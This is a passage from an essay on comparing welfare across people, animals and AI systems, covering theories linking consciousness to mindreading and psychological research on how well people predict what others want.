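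$$(e,\text{Ben}) \prec (e^{+},\text{Ann}) \prec (h,\text{Ann}) \prec (h^{+},\text{Ben}) \prec (e,\text{Ben}),$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". The list requires the steps from one person to the other, and Ann's and Ben's own preferences require the rest. Ben is therefore worse off than himself. The contradiction depends on counting tiny advantages, so it doesn't threaten the judgement about Zara and Juan, whose circumstances are very far apart.

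The ranking could have gaps either because nobody can tell which of Ann and Ben is better off, or because there is no fact about which of them is. Pivato compares these possibilities to two theories of time. In classical physics, two distant events either happened at the same time or one happened first, even if our measurements are too poor to show which. In special relativity, some pairs of distant events have no order. More information might help the friend with the ticket if the answer is merely unknown, but if there is no answer, the friend may as well toss a coin.

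Imagination can have a limited role here. In another of Pivato's models, people judge accurately only about minds close to their own, and we combine these judgements into a wider ranking, provided they are consistent. People do compare somewhat different minds when they say they enjoy the piano more now than they did as teenagers, but they remember being those teenagers, whereas Ann doesn't remember being Ben. In the model with $c=2$, errors would also grow along a chain of judgements, since two steps that could each be wrong by a factor of 2 could together be wrong by a factor of 4.

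### Bats, elephants and ants

Imagining being an animal of another species is much harder. The philosopher Thomas Nagel used bats as his example in his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Bats find their way mainly by listening to echoes. We can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in our mouths and hanging upside down, but Nagel thinks this would show us only what it would be like for *us* to behave like bats. He allows that bats probably have some form of pain, fear and hunger, but thinks we can't conceive what these are like for a bat.

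We may not need to know what an animal's pain is like to have some idea of how bad it is. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, consider a dog with a severed artery and a man with a paper cut. Other things being equal, it seems plausible that a medical professional should treat the dog first, and this judgement doesn't require imagining being a dog.

Harder cases require a common scale. Some animals may be capable of much stronger feelings than others, so setting every animal's worst state at −1 and its best at 1 would repeat the mistake of the zero-one rule. Fischer and Sebo therefore give each kind of animal a welfare range, which runs from its worst possible state to its best. In their illustration, an elephant's range is −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's is −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it could be has a welfare of −0.09, and an ant that is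 50% as badly off as it could be has a welfare of −0.0045. With these invented numbers, the elephant's suffering is as bad as that of 20 such ants.

Researchers estimate welfare ranges using proxies, which are observable features that might indicate how strongly an animal can feel. In 2023, a project that Fischer led at the research organisation Rethink Priorities combined evidence about dozens of behavioural and cognitive traits with other indicators, including neuron counts. Its middle estimate for chickens was about a third of the human range, but the 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.87, a more than 400-fold difference. We need a better estimate only when the right policy depends on where in that interval the true value lies, and in those cases the middle estimate shouldn't give us much confidence.

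Using proxies does not require anyone to imagine being a chicken, but it does require assuming, as Fischer and Sebo say, that animals' welfare states have broadly similar structures, functions and origins. A shared origin may not be enough to make welfare comparable even within one species. Some writers argue that humans' utility functions should be similar in structure, and so comparable, because all humans belong to the same species. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, finds this argument unconvincing as it stands. One difficulty is that evolution favours useful behaviour. If two animals would behave identically although one felt everything ten times as strongly, there is no obvious reason why natural selection would remove the difference.

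### Machines

Comparisons between animals and AI systems can't rely on a shared biological origin. Fischer and Sebo call these comparisons "intersubstrate", because an animal's body is carbon-based and a computer is silicon-based. They imagine a firefighter who can save either an ant in a burning house or a virtual human in a burning virtual house. The firefighter could decide by comparing their cognitive complexity. But even if animals that process more information tend to have stronger feelings, a machine that does as much processing as an animal might have stronger feelings, weaker ones or none.

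Fischer and Sebo are nonetheless cautiously optimistic, partly because people have often thought a comparison impossible and then found a way to make it. This history is weak evidence, since earlier methods relied on features that humans or animals share, and such features may be missing here. Their more persuasive point is that a rough comparison is sometimes enough. To find a policy that makes some beings better off and none worse off, we would need to know which changes are good or bad for each of them, but not by how much.

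They also suggest that comparisons might be easier if welfare consists in satisfying desires, because desires may be easier to observe than experiences. However, a machine's choices might show what it prefers but, like Ben's, they wouldn't show how strong its desires are compared with anyone else's. Williams's solution wouldn't help with a machine that felt nothing, because the machine would have no pleasure or displeasure to measure its desires by.

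Unlike ants, AI systems may one day be able to describe their experiences. Fischer and Sebo think it is reasonable to distrust such reports at present, but that better research might make some of them credible. A system trained on human writing could describe pain fluently without feeling any. Training could also lead a system to deny feelings that it did have.

Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that people can't take up ChatGPT's point of view because it doesn't have one. Nagel's problem is different, since a bat presumably has a point of view that we can't reach. Currie considers three accounts of empathy, which involve sharing another's emotions, understanding what they value, or understanding what they believe. To understand Sarah, an activist who has to choose between staying in her coastal community and leaving to study law, we need to know what that community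 means to her. Currie argues that nothing matters to ChatGPT in this way, and that its answers reflect statistical relations between words rather than beliefs or values.

Currie is right that we can't empathise with something that has no emotions, values or beliefs, but the evidence that ChatGPT has none is less conclusive. When Currie asked GPT-4o whether love was a good value, it answered that it had no personal preferences, but Currie acknowledges that its training might have produced this answer whether or not it was true. Currie also says it is unsettled whether ChatGPT has a model of the world, so it is hard to be certain that it has no beliefs. Because the argument is mostly about GPT-4o, it may not apply to systems that pursue their own goals over long periods.

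Imagination is unlikely to settle the matter. Currie describes evidence that even young children attribute goals to a box moving towards a target on a screen, and that people are more inclined to take the perspective of things that seem human. So a chatbot that writes like a person will prompt its users to imagine what it wants, whether or not it wants anything.

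## Whether feeling depends on the capacity to model other minds

People readily imagine feelings in things that may have none. Some theorists suspect that the capacity to model minds, which lets the friend imagine being Ann, also helps to explain why being Ann feels like anything at all.

Feeling could depend on modelling minds in several ways. According to an evolutionary version, our ancestors became conscious because consciousness helped them to understand each other. According to a constitutive version, a pain feels like something only in a creature that can represent mental states, and so can think of the pain as a pain. According to a self-modelling version, a creature needs a model of itself to feel anything, but not necessarily a model of anyone else. A newborn baby that understands nothing about minds might still feel pain if the evolutionary version is true, but couldn't if the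 constitutive version is true.

"Sentience" is also ambiguous. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Sentience and Moral Status* that some writers use the word for consciousness in general and others only for pleasant and unpleasant experience. The theories here are mostly about consciousness in general, but they also bear on pleasure and pain, because a creature with no conscious experience can't feel either.

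### Humphrey's inner eye

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey developed the evolutionary version between 1980 and 1986. *Consciousness* (Humphrey, 1982) begins with two beliefs that many biologists hold but that can't both be true: that consciousness is entirely private, and that it evolved because it was useful. Natural selection can favour a trait only if it affects how well animals survive and reproduce, so consciousness must make some difference to what animals do.

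To find the difference, Humphrey asks why he is looking in the larder, and answers that he feels hungry. He takes this hunger to correspond to a state of the brain mechanism that controls his behaviour. Nobody else can observe this mechanism directly, but consciousness works like an inner eye that lets him see it. Our unconscious ancestors would have looked for food when they needed it, without feeling hungry. They could have explained their behaviour from the outside, as behaviourist psychologists do, by noticing that five hours had passed since their last meal or that they fidgeted less after a snack.

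Humphrey thinks this was good enough until social life became more complicated. By three or four million years ago, and possibly much earlier, human ancestors were living in groups whose members relied on each other for food, care and teaching but still had their own loyalties. Anyone who could foresee what the others would do had an advantage. Someone with an inner eye already knew from their own case that hunger sends them to the larder, and could assume the same of other people, while a behaviourist had to work out such patterns from scratch. Humphrey compares this to someone with a fire at home who sees smoke rise from a neighbour's chimney and can hardly help inferring that the neighbour has a fire too.

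Humphrey's theory is close to Goldman's account of simulation, with an evolutionary history added. However, it doesn't imply that people must understand others to feel. In his account, people use feelings they already have to understand others, so someone who had never met another person could still feel hungry.

The chimney example also shows that the inner eye would do little to help us compare desires. I can infer from the smoke that my neighbour has a fire, but not that it is hotter than mine.

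A more serious problem is that the argument explains why a brain would benefit from information about its own states, but not why those states should feel like anything. A brain could register that its energy was low, use this to explain the trip to the larder, and assume that other brains work the same way, without any feeling of hunger. Humphrey overlooked this possibility because he identified consciousness with looking inward. He wrote that some people would call that self-consciousness, but "what other kind of consciousness there is I do not know". One plausible answer is plain feeling, such as an ache you have but aren't thinking about.

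Humphrey later backed away from the inner-eye hypothesis, according to Korn Ferry's *I've Been Told I'm Serving The Devil* (2014), an interview with him. He now thinks the main purpose of consciousness is more personal and has to do with sensation. He still believes that observing our own minds helps us understand other people, but he no longer thinks this explains why sensations feel as they do. He allows that a machine such as an aircraft's autopilot could monitor and report on its own states without feeling anything.

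Humphrey's newer explanation starts with simple sea creatures that wriggled towards or away from whatever touched them. Their descendants stopped acting out these responses and kept them inside the brain, as signals that travel in loops. He thinks the loops eventually gave sensations their peculiar quality, and that natural selection preserved this quality because it made creatures value their own existence. He told Korn Ferry that it also leads people to regard others as equally precious. He therefore now treats understanding and valuing other people as one of the benefits of consciousness rather than its origin.

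In 1982 Humphrey doubted that any other species had become conscious, although he thought biologists should leave the question open for great apes and social carnivores. In his 2022 book *Sentience*, he attributed felt sensations to mammals and birds generally. If a theory starts from sensation, there is much less reason to restrict feeling to animals that are good at modelling other minds.

### Thoughts about one's own pain

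In the 1990s, Peter Carruthers defended the constitutive version with a higher-order thought theory. On his view, a cat with an injured paw may limp, cry out and want the pain to stop, but the pain doesn't feel like anything unless the cat can also think of its state as a pain. *Sympathy and subjectivity* takes it as generally agreed that cats, dogs, sheep and pigs can't have such thoughts, and leaves open whether apes can.

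Carruthers's evidence includes cases in which people perceive things without being aware of them. Patients with blindsight, a result of damage to visual areas of the brain, can point to a light that they say they can't see. Absent-minded drivers steer round corners without noticing. Carruthers argues that people are unaware of these perceptions because the perceptions aren't available to higher-order thought.

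People with blindsight also have great difficulty using what they detect to make plans, whereas a dog that sees a ball can remember where it went and fetch it later. We could explain blindsight by saying that the information doesn't reach enough of the brain, without appealing to thoughts about experiences. On that explanation, the dog's perception would resemble normal human sight more than blindsight.

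To connect feeling with mindreading, Carruthers must also assume that thinking about our own mental states depends on the same capacity as thinking about other people's. Humphrey's inner eye would be a counterexample, since it lets people observe their own minds before they apply what they learn to anyone else.

Carruthers eventually gave up the higher-order theory. In his 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds*, he defended a global workspace theory, on which a mental state becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. This doesn't require thoughts about mental states. He still did not conclude that cats feel pain. Other animals' brains resemble ours in only some of the relevant respects, and he argued that there is therefore often no fact about whether our concept of conscious feeling applies to them.

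### Whether unfelt frustration deserves sympathy

While he still believed that most animals' pains were unfelt, Carruthers changed his mind about whether those pains mattered. In 1992 he had tentatively argued that sympathy for such animals was inappropriate, but in *Sympathy and subjectivity* he argues that a frustrated desire can harm even an animal that feels nothing.

Carruthers begins his argument with what makes pain bad. People who have taken certain kinds of morphine report that their pain feels the same as before but no longer bothers them. He infers that pain harms us by frustrating our desire to be without it, not through the sensation itself.

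But Carruthers doesn't think every frustrated desire is a harm. He imagines a woman who pays for a statue of her late husband, then leaves Earth forever in a rocket with no radio. Lightning later destroys the statue. Carruthers thinks this doesn't harm her, because she will never know. In his view, a frustrated desire harms someone only if they believe they haven't got what they want. A hungry animal can meet this condition without thinking about its own desires, because it only has to want food and be aware that it isn't eating.

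To show that the frustration need not be felt, Carruthers imagines a man called Phenumb, who has goals like anyone else's but feels no satisfaction when he achieves them and no disappointment when he fails. If Phenumb struggles with an important project and asks for help, it seems right to sympathise and help him, even though success won't make him feel any better.

Phenumb differs from a cat because he knows what he wants and can judge which of his desires are important. Carruthers replies with the case of Mary, who is trying to give up smoking. She craves a cigarette but wishes not to satisfy the craving. We can sympathise with her frustrated craving although she has no higher-order desire to satisfy it. Carruthers concludes that if a simple frustrated desire is enough for sympathy in her case, it can be enough in a cat's.

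This last step is doubtful, because Mary and Phenumb are both conscious. Phenumb sees, hears and can feel pain, and lacks only the feelings that normally accompany success and failure. Two thought experiments by Chalmers suggest that being conscious may matter. In one, a runaway trolley will kill either one conscious human or five "zombies", which resemble humans as closely as possible but have no consciousness. He would save the human. The other involves "Vulcans", who are conscious and have goals but never feel pleasure, pain or emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive, and that a Vulcan's life matters about as much as an ordinary human's.

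If these judgements are right, feelings of satisfaction and frustration aren't necessary for someone's goals to matter, but consciousness of some kind may be. We could then infer little about a cat that was never conscious from our sympathy for Phenumb. Chalmers is less sure about zombies than about Vulcans, though. If he had to kill either a conscious chicken or a whole planet of zombies, he would kill the chicken, partly because of the small chance that zombies matter.

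If unfelt frustrations matter, we also have to compare them. Carruthers suggests measuring the strength of a desire by which desires an agent would satisfy first, or by what it would give up to satisfy them. This lets us compare a cat's desire for food with its desire for warmth, but not with Ben's desire to hear Mozart. Choices alone don't put the cat's desires and Ben's on a common scale, and we can't use Williams's way of fixing one because, on Carruthers's assumptions, the cat feels neither pleasure nor displeasure. Imagining being the cat would mislead us, because we would imagine feelings it didn't have.

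### Modelling oneself

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also denies that most animals feel anything. In his view, a pig that grunts with satisfaction lacks the reflective machinery needed for there to be someone who enjoys it, so the pig isn't having a simpler version of human pleasure. He compares the pig to a simple neural network that adjusts its connections after an error. We don't suppose that the adjustment hurts, because we don't imagine anyone inside to feel it. He thinks even such a simple adjustment could feel like something in a system that had a reflective model of itself.

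Yudkowsky applies the same view to people. According to Rival Voices, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren’t Conscious and I Know Why*, he would be more surprised to learn that a newborn baby was sentient than that a cow was. He would still avoid hurting babies, because he worries about harm to the sentient people they will become. He also takes seriously the idea that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is.

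Rival Voices compares the disagreement to one about whether a refrigerator light is always on. Most people assume that experience is there all along and that reflection only reveals it, as if opening the door showed a light that was already on. Yudkowsky thinks reflection produces the experience, as opening the door turns on the light.

The statements by Yudkowsky described here require only that a conscious creature can model itself, although some readers have taken him to mean that consciousness requires sophisticated social reasoning. His statements would support a link between consciousness and mindreading only if a creature needed to model others in order to model itself.

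His colleague Nate Soares explains the reasoning behind the view in a reply quoted in *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (Bensinger 2021). Soares thinks we should first find the mental processes that cause people to *say* they are conscious, and then ask whether other animals have them. He suggests that recognising oneself in a mirror may be a reasonable sign of one such process.

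This method is partly right, because if feelings had no influence on what people say about them, it would be a remarkable coincidence that people described them correctly. But talking about a feeling takes more than having one. To report a toothache, I need a mouth, a language and some way to represent my own state. A dog may have a toothache without the language or the self-representation. A list of everything that leads people to talk about consciousness would therefore include processes needed only for talking, and Yudkowsky still has to show that self-modelling isn't one of them.

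Experiences in meditation don't settle the question either. Some meditators report that their sense of self faded while their surroundings looked more vivid. This is some evidence against the idea that we feel things only when we are consciously thinking about ourselves. But the meditators must have kept track of their own state well enough to describe it later, so their brains may still have had a working self-model.

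Rob Bensinger, who has worked with Yudkowsky, suspects instead that consciousness evolved in response to language, though he gives this no more than even odds. A monkey can scream when it is hungry without having a consistent story about itself. People who can talk have to explain what they did yesterday and what they will do tomorrow, and listeners notice when the explanations don't fit together. Bensinger thinks consciousness evolved partly because listeners' attempts to understand a speaker put strong pressure on the speaker's brain to represent itself as a single, coherent person.

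When someone asked Bensinger whether children who never learned a language could feel pain, he replied that his argument was "evolutionary, not developmental". Language could be the reason humans became conscious even if a child without language is conscious too. An individual can have a trait without the benefit that explains why it evolved, so Humphrey's 1982 theory is also compatible with newborns feeling pain. Yudkowsky and the early Carruthers can't use the same reply, because their theories are about what has to happen in a mind for it to feel anything.

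Sam Rosen objected to Bensinger that evolution usually proceeds in small steps. It seems more likely that pigs already felt hunger and pain, and that humans learned to talk about these feelings, than that a whole set of unconscious drives suddenly became conscious in humans. If that had happened, we would also need to explain why humans became conscious of hunger and lust but not of their immune systems.

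Social life might instead affect how *much* animals feel. Bensinger cites the neuroscientist Barbara Finlay's hypothesis that humans evolved to feel more pain than other primates because people in pain could ask for help and had a good chance of getting it. She and her colleagues used childbirth as an example, since labour pains can begin before any injury and may have served to bring helpers. They did not claim that other animals feel no pain. If the hypothesis is right, it matters for comparing human and animal welfare, but it wouldn't mean that feeling depends on mindreading.

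### Animals that may feel without reading minds

Pain would be useful even to an animal that never thought about other minds, because it would lead the animal to protect a wound and avoid whatever caused it. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook reported that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had received a painful injection of acid and came to prefer one where a local anaesthetic had relieved them. Most octopuses live largely alone, so the need to predict companions is unlikely to explain why they would have evolved to feel pain.

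Bensinger would answer that avoiding injury is too simple to require consciousness, because we already know how to build machines that do it. A brain might contain a conscious part that did something more complicated, such as remembering what places looked like, while an unconscious part learned to avoid damage. David Manheim replied that evolved brains are too tangled to divide that neatly. The octopus experiment partly supports his reply, because the animals seemed to connect the pain with a place and with relief from it. Still, someone who already believes that feeling requires a self-model can describe the same behaviour without mentioning feeling.

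The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory comes closer to connecting feeling with mindreading. It holds that the brain controls its attention with the help of a simplified model of that attention. The model leaves out the physical details, so people come to believe they have a mysterious inner awareness. In 2011 Graziano and Sabine Kastner proposed that the brain uses the same machinery to attribute awareness to other people and to itself.

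Graziano doesn't conclude from this that only species with an advanced understanding of other minds are conscious. According to a commenter on Bensinger's post, he thinks that mammals, birds and reptiles are conscious, gives octopuses even odds, and is very sceptical about fish and arthropods. Reptiles aren't known for understanding each other's minds, so on a theory like this, a basic model of attention may be enough for consciousness, even if humans later used the same machinery for much more sophisticated mindreading.

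Birch (2025) says in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* that attributing conscious experience to all vertebrates and many invertebrates has become less controversial. He cites the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of researchers launched in 2024. According to a passage quoted in *An emerging new picture of animal consciousness*, learning, planning and problem-solving are evidence of consciousness, though not proof, when conscious processing would explain the same behaviour well in a human or other mammal.

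That is a sensible standard if we don't know which theory is correct. It would not persuade a committed higher-order theorist, who thinks an animal could do all these things without feeling anything. But the theorist needs a strong independent argument for that view, and blindsight and absent-minded driving, which are used to support it, have a good alternative explanation.

### People in whom feeling and mindreading come apart

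To refute the claim that feeling requires mindreading, we would need someone who feels things but can't attribute mental states. Someone who understands other people's pain but has never felt any would instead cast doubt on the claim that understanding a feeling requires having had it. These two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse.

Autism is the most commonly discussed case of difficulty with mindreading. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed children a doll called Sally, who put a marble in a basket and left. While she was gone, another doll moved the marble to a box. The children had to say where Sally would look for it. Only 4 of 20 autistic children correctly chose the basket, compared with 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome.

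The other 16 autistic children could obviously feel pain, so the result counts against any constitutive theory on which conscious feeling requires an understanding of false beliefs. It doesn't refute a theory that requires only simpler concepts, such as wanting or hurting, which the children may well have had. Many autistic people pass tests of this kind, so autism isn't a general inability to attribute mental states. The finding has little bearing on Humphrey's theory, which is about how the species became conscious, or on Yudkowsky's, since children can model themselves without being good at predicting what Sally will do.

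People with psychopathy can understand what others are thinking yet be unusually unmoved by their suffering. In 1996 James Blair and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders could work out what characters in stories were thinking about as well as other offenders could. The following year, they showed pictures to 18 psychopathic offenders and 18 others and measured small changes in sweating. The psychopathic group responded less to pictures of people in distress, but the groups responded similarly to threatening pictures. This supports the distinction between mindreading and sympathy, but it doesn't count against any version of the claim that feeling depends on mindreading, because these offenders could both feel and read minds.

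People born unable to feel physical pain provide a better test of Humphrey's account of how we understand others. He told Korn Ferry that we can understand what it is like to be someone else only to the extent that we have been in a very similar situation ourselves. If Humphrey is right, people who have never felt pain should be poor judges of other people's pain. Chalmers describes Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who doesn't feel pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but has plenty of pleasant experiences.

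The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested this in 2006 with twelve patients who had been insensitive to pain from birth. The patients rated how painful various injuries would be from verbal descriptions, and their ratings were similar to those of people who feel pain normally. They were also about as likely as others to recognise pain in facial expressions. But when they watched videos of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, their ratings were lower and varied more. Patients who scored higher on a measure of emotional empathy also gave higher pain ratings, a relationship the researchers did not find in the comparison group.

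These patients have feelings and can model other minds, so they aren't a counterexample to the constitutive version. They do show that Humphrey's claim about understanding others is too strong. People can learn a good deal about pain from faces and from what others say, without having felt it themselves. Their own experience seems to matter most when they can see what happened to someone but not how that person reacted. The friend with the ticket is in a similar position, because neither Ann nor Ben has missed the concert yet and the friend can't see how disappointed either would be.

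## How well people predict what others want

If Goldman is right that simulation is reliable, people should be reasonably good at predicting what others want. The easiest way to do this is to assume that others want what we would want. This can go badly wrong, but it is often better than ignoring our own preferences.

### When projection is good statistics

Suppose the friend loves Mozart and has no idea how common this is. Let $p$ be the share of people in town who would enjoy the concert, and suppose that the friend starts out thinking every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The friend is also one of the people in town, and a randomly chosen person is more likely to enjoy the concert if $p$ is high. Bayes' rule therefore weights each value of $p$ in proportion to $p$ itself, which turns the flat distribution into one with density $2p$. The chance that the next person will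 enjoy the concert is the average of $p$ under this new distribution:

$$\int_0^1 p\,(2p)\,dp = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If $k$ out of $n$ people like the concert, the same reasoning gives the next person a $(k+1)/(n+2)$ chance of liking it. If the friend is the only person observed, the chance is $(1+1)/(1+2)$, or 2/3 again. The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended projection in this way in 1989, as Krueger and Clement explain in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994).

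Dawes was responding to a Stanford experiment in which researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board with a slogan such as "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed estimated, on average, that about 62% of other students would agree too. Students who refused put the figure at about 33%. *The “False Consensus Effect”* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) treated this difference as an egocentric bias, because people overestimated how common their own choice was.

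At least one group's average had to be wrong, but both could still be reasonable, because each student knew their own choice and so the two groups had different evidence. By Dawes's calculation, someone with no other evidence should say 67% after agreeing and 33% after refusing, which is close to what the students said.

Projection can even predict someone's preferences more accurately than thinking hard about them. In a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch, married people would have predicted their partner's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them about everything (cited in Eyal, Steffel and Epley, *Perspective Mistaking*, 2018). Married couples tend to have similar opinions, so guesses about where they differ can introduce more errors than they remove.

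The case for projection gets weaker as people learn more about others' tastes. If the friend already knows the tastes of 100 other people, 50 of whom like Mozart, the friend's own love of Mozart should raise the estimate only from 50% to 50.5%. The calculation also depends on the friend being a random member of the group, and a music student's tastes would be a poor guide to the town's.

### When people project too much

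Krueger and Clement tested whether people project their own views onto others only as much as their evidence justifies. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements, such as "I like poetry", and then what percentage of adults would agree with each. For every statement, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed, though only about half of these differences were statistically significant. The researchers warned some students about the bias and showed some the correct percentage after each estimate, but neither the warnings nor the feedback reduced the projection.

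The students would nonetheless have done worse if they had ignored their own preferences, which accounted for almost everything they got right about which statements were popular. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true percentages, and this fell to 0.01 once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers.

The students couldn't tell when to project their own opinions onto others. A student with typical opinions should project more than one with unusual opinions, but how typical the students were had practically no relationship with how much they projected. People with unusual tastes therefore make the largest errors. SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, also reports that false consensus effects are much stronger among people in the minority. A friend who loves an obscure composer is more likely than one who loves Mozart to overestimate Ann's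 interest in the music.

People also give their own preference too much weight when they have other evidence. In another experiment, Krueger and Clement had students read about the sandwich-board study and imagine meeting participants who had all agreed to wear the board. After 20 participants, the formula gives an estimate above 90%, and a student's own choice should change it by less than five percentage points. Students who would have worn the board estimated 67% on average, and the others estimated 52%. Both groups gave the 20 participants too little weight, and the gap between their estimates was three times as large as it should have been.

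Students noticed projection in others. After learning one other person's answer, they expected that person to overestimate how many people shared it. But when the students revised their own estimates, they still gave their own answer more than twice as much weight as the other person's.

One possible explanation is that people want their own choices to seem normal. If so, they might project more when they choose first and then estimate what others would choose. A 1985 meta-analysis found no evidence of this, according to FORRT's textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect*. The idea that people who make different choices are picturing different things has better support. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) describes larger effects for questions that leave more room for interpretation. The friend may be imagining a great orchestra while Ben is imagining three hours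 on a hard chair. If so, the friend is wrong about what Ben expects the evening to be like, and a short conversation could correct that.

### Starting from oneself and stopping too soon

Projection may persist because people start with their own view and then adjust it. Nicholas Epley, Boaz Keysar, Leaf Van Boven and Thomas Gilovich tested this idea in 2004. In some experiments, participants knew something that made a phone message sound sarcastic or sincere, and judged how it would sound to people who didn't know it. Their judgements leaned towards how the message sounded to them. Participants also took longer to decide that someone else would hear the message differently than to decide that the person would hear it the same way, as expected if adjusting takes time. The bias grew when participants had to hurry and shrank when they could earn money for being accurate.

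The researchers also found that people tend to stop adjusting once they reach a plausible answer. Suppose the friend's own disappointment at missing the concert would be 9 out of 10, and any rating between 3 and 7 seems plausible for Ben. The friend will adjust down from 9 and stop near 7. Another friend, who doesn't care for Mozart and starts from 1, will stop near 3. Both know the same things about Ben and have tried to allow for his tastes, but their answers still reflect their own tastes.

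Hunger and thirst can shift the starting point within an hour. In 2003, Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym about hikers lost in the woods without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely than those about to exercise to say that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. These judgements closely followed how people said they would feel in the hikers' place. Like the coffee-mug findings, this suggests that people simulate others' feelings but not very reliably, because the hikers' thirst doesn't depend on whether the person judging it has just exercised.

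People may not project their own feelings equally onto everyone. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth reported in 2012 that people who were cold or thirsty attributed more of the same discomfort to a hiker who shared their political views, but not to a hiker who held opposing ones. A lonely friend might therefore overestimate how badly Ann needs an evening out, because Ann seems similar to the friend, and make no such error about Ben. The comparison between Ann and Ben could then be wrong, whereas it might still be correct if the friend's mood affected both predictions equally.

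Practice may help people overcome such biases. *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* reports that practice at seeing things from another position can remove the bias in a spatial task. It leaves open whether practice would similarly affect judgements about preferences and emotions.

### Imagining and asking

The usual advice for overcoming these biases is to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Eyal and colleagues described eight tests of understanding other people to 336 people and asked whether this advice would improve performance. About two-thirds expected it to. The researchers then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent improvement.

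In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers from photographs or short videos by identifying emotions, spotting fake smiles or detecting lies. Some first read instructions to adopt the stranger's perspective "as if you were that person". Across 1,103 participants, those who received the instructions were about a quarter of a standard deviation less accurate than those who didn't. The effect varied between experiments, so it is only weak evidence that imagining the stranger's perspective reduces accuracy, but there was no sign that doing so generally improves it.

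Photographs of strangers give people little information, so the next nine experiments used couples, or strangers who had just met and talked. The 825 participants mostly predicted how much the other person would like certain activities, films, jokes or works of art, or whether they would agree with certain opinions. Instructions to take the other person's perspective slightly increased the average error and did not significantly affect two other measures of accuracy.

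Accuracy depended much more on whom people were judging. Without special instructions, people's predictions of their partner's ratings of 37 activities had a correlation of about 0.65 with the actual ratings. For strangers who had just met, the correlation was 0.40 for films and 0.16 for jokes. So people are fairly good at predicting the preferences of someone they know, although some of this accuracy may come from partners having similar tastes.

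The instructions did change how people thought. In an adult version of the test with Sally's marble, a girl's violin is moved while she is out. Participants who tried to take her perspective thought it less likely that she would look in its new place. They were less influenced by what they knew and she didn't, which improves accuracy when that knowledge causes the error. In most of the other tasks, participants had no better information to replace their own view with.

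The last experiment tested asking as a way to get better information. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were their partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

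| | Average error on a 7-point scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined their partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking was clearly the best method, but the participants hardly noticed. Every group greatly overestimated how many answers it had got right, and people's confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy. So the friend can't use how certain they feel to judge whether they have understood Ben.

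Asking questions gave people particular facts about their partner without improving their general understanding of that partner. People who asked about half of the statements predicted those answers better, as expected, but did no better than the control group on the other half. The researchers had chosen unrelated statements, so knowing what someone thought of Paris was little help in predicting their views on the police.

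When patients are too ill to decide for themselves, a relative often has to act as their surrogate and say what treatment they would want. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were no more accurate. This may be because a general conversation about the end of life doesn't reveal whether someone would want a feeding tube after a stroke.

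Eyal and colleagues' results don't refute Goldman's claim that people simulate. Their experiments tested whether telling people to take someone's perspective helps, but people may do this without being told. In one experiment, the control group rated their effort to take the other person's perspective at 5.2 out of 7, and the instructed group rated theirs at 5.5. If both groups were already simulating, we can conclude only that trying harder adds little accuracy.

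*Measured but not induced perspective-taking predicts success in coalition formation* (2025) reports that people who scored higher on a measure of perspective-taking had better economic outcomes when they negotiated coalitions. Telling people to take others' perspectives helped only if they actively did so. This is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because those who made the effort may have been better negotiators anyway, and people can get a good deal without accurately predicting anyone's preferences.

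According to the review *Through a looking glass darkly*, perspective-taking is likely to improve accuracy "only in very specific circumstances", and the most widely effective method is to get the other person's perspective directly. The friend would do this by asking Ann and Ben about the concert. Both will probably say they would love to go, which shows that each wants the ticket but not who wants it more.

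### Toddlers and jays

In their second year, children seem to start recognising that other people can want different things from them. In 1997, Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik gave 159 children, aged 14 or 18 months, a choice between crackers and raw broccoli. Most preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods, looked delighted by one and disgusted by the other, and held out her hand for some. When she had looked delighted by the broccoli, the 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, but about 70% of the 18-month-olds gave her broccoli.

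The older children tended to give the experimenter crackers when she had enjoyed those, so they weren't just getting rid of a food they disliked. But a child could succeed by connecting the broccoli with her smile, without understanding that she wanted it. Ted Ruffman and colleagues re-examined the task in 2018 and questioned whether it shows that toddlers understand that desires differ from person to person.

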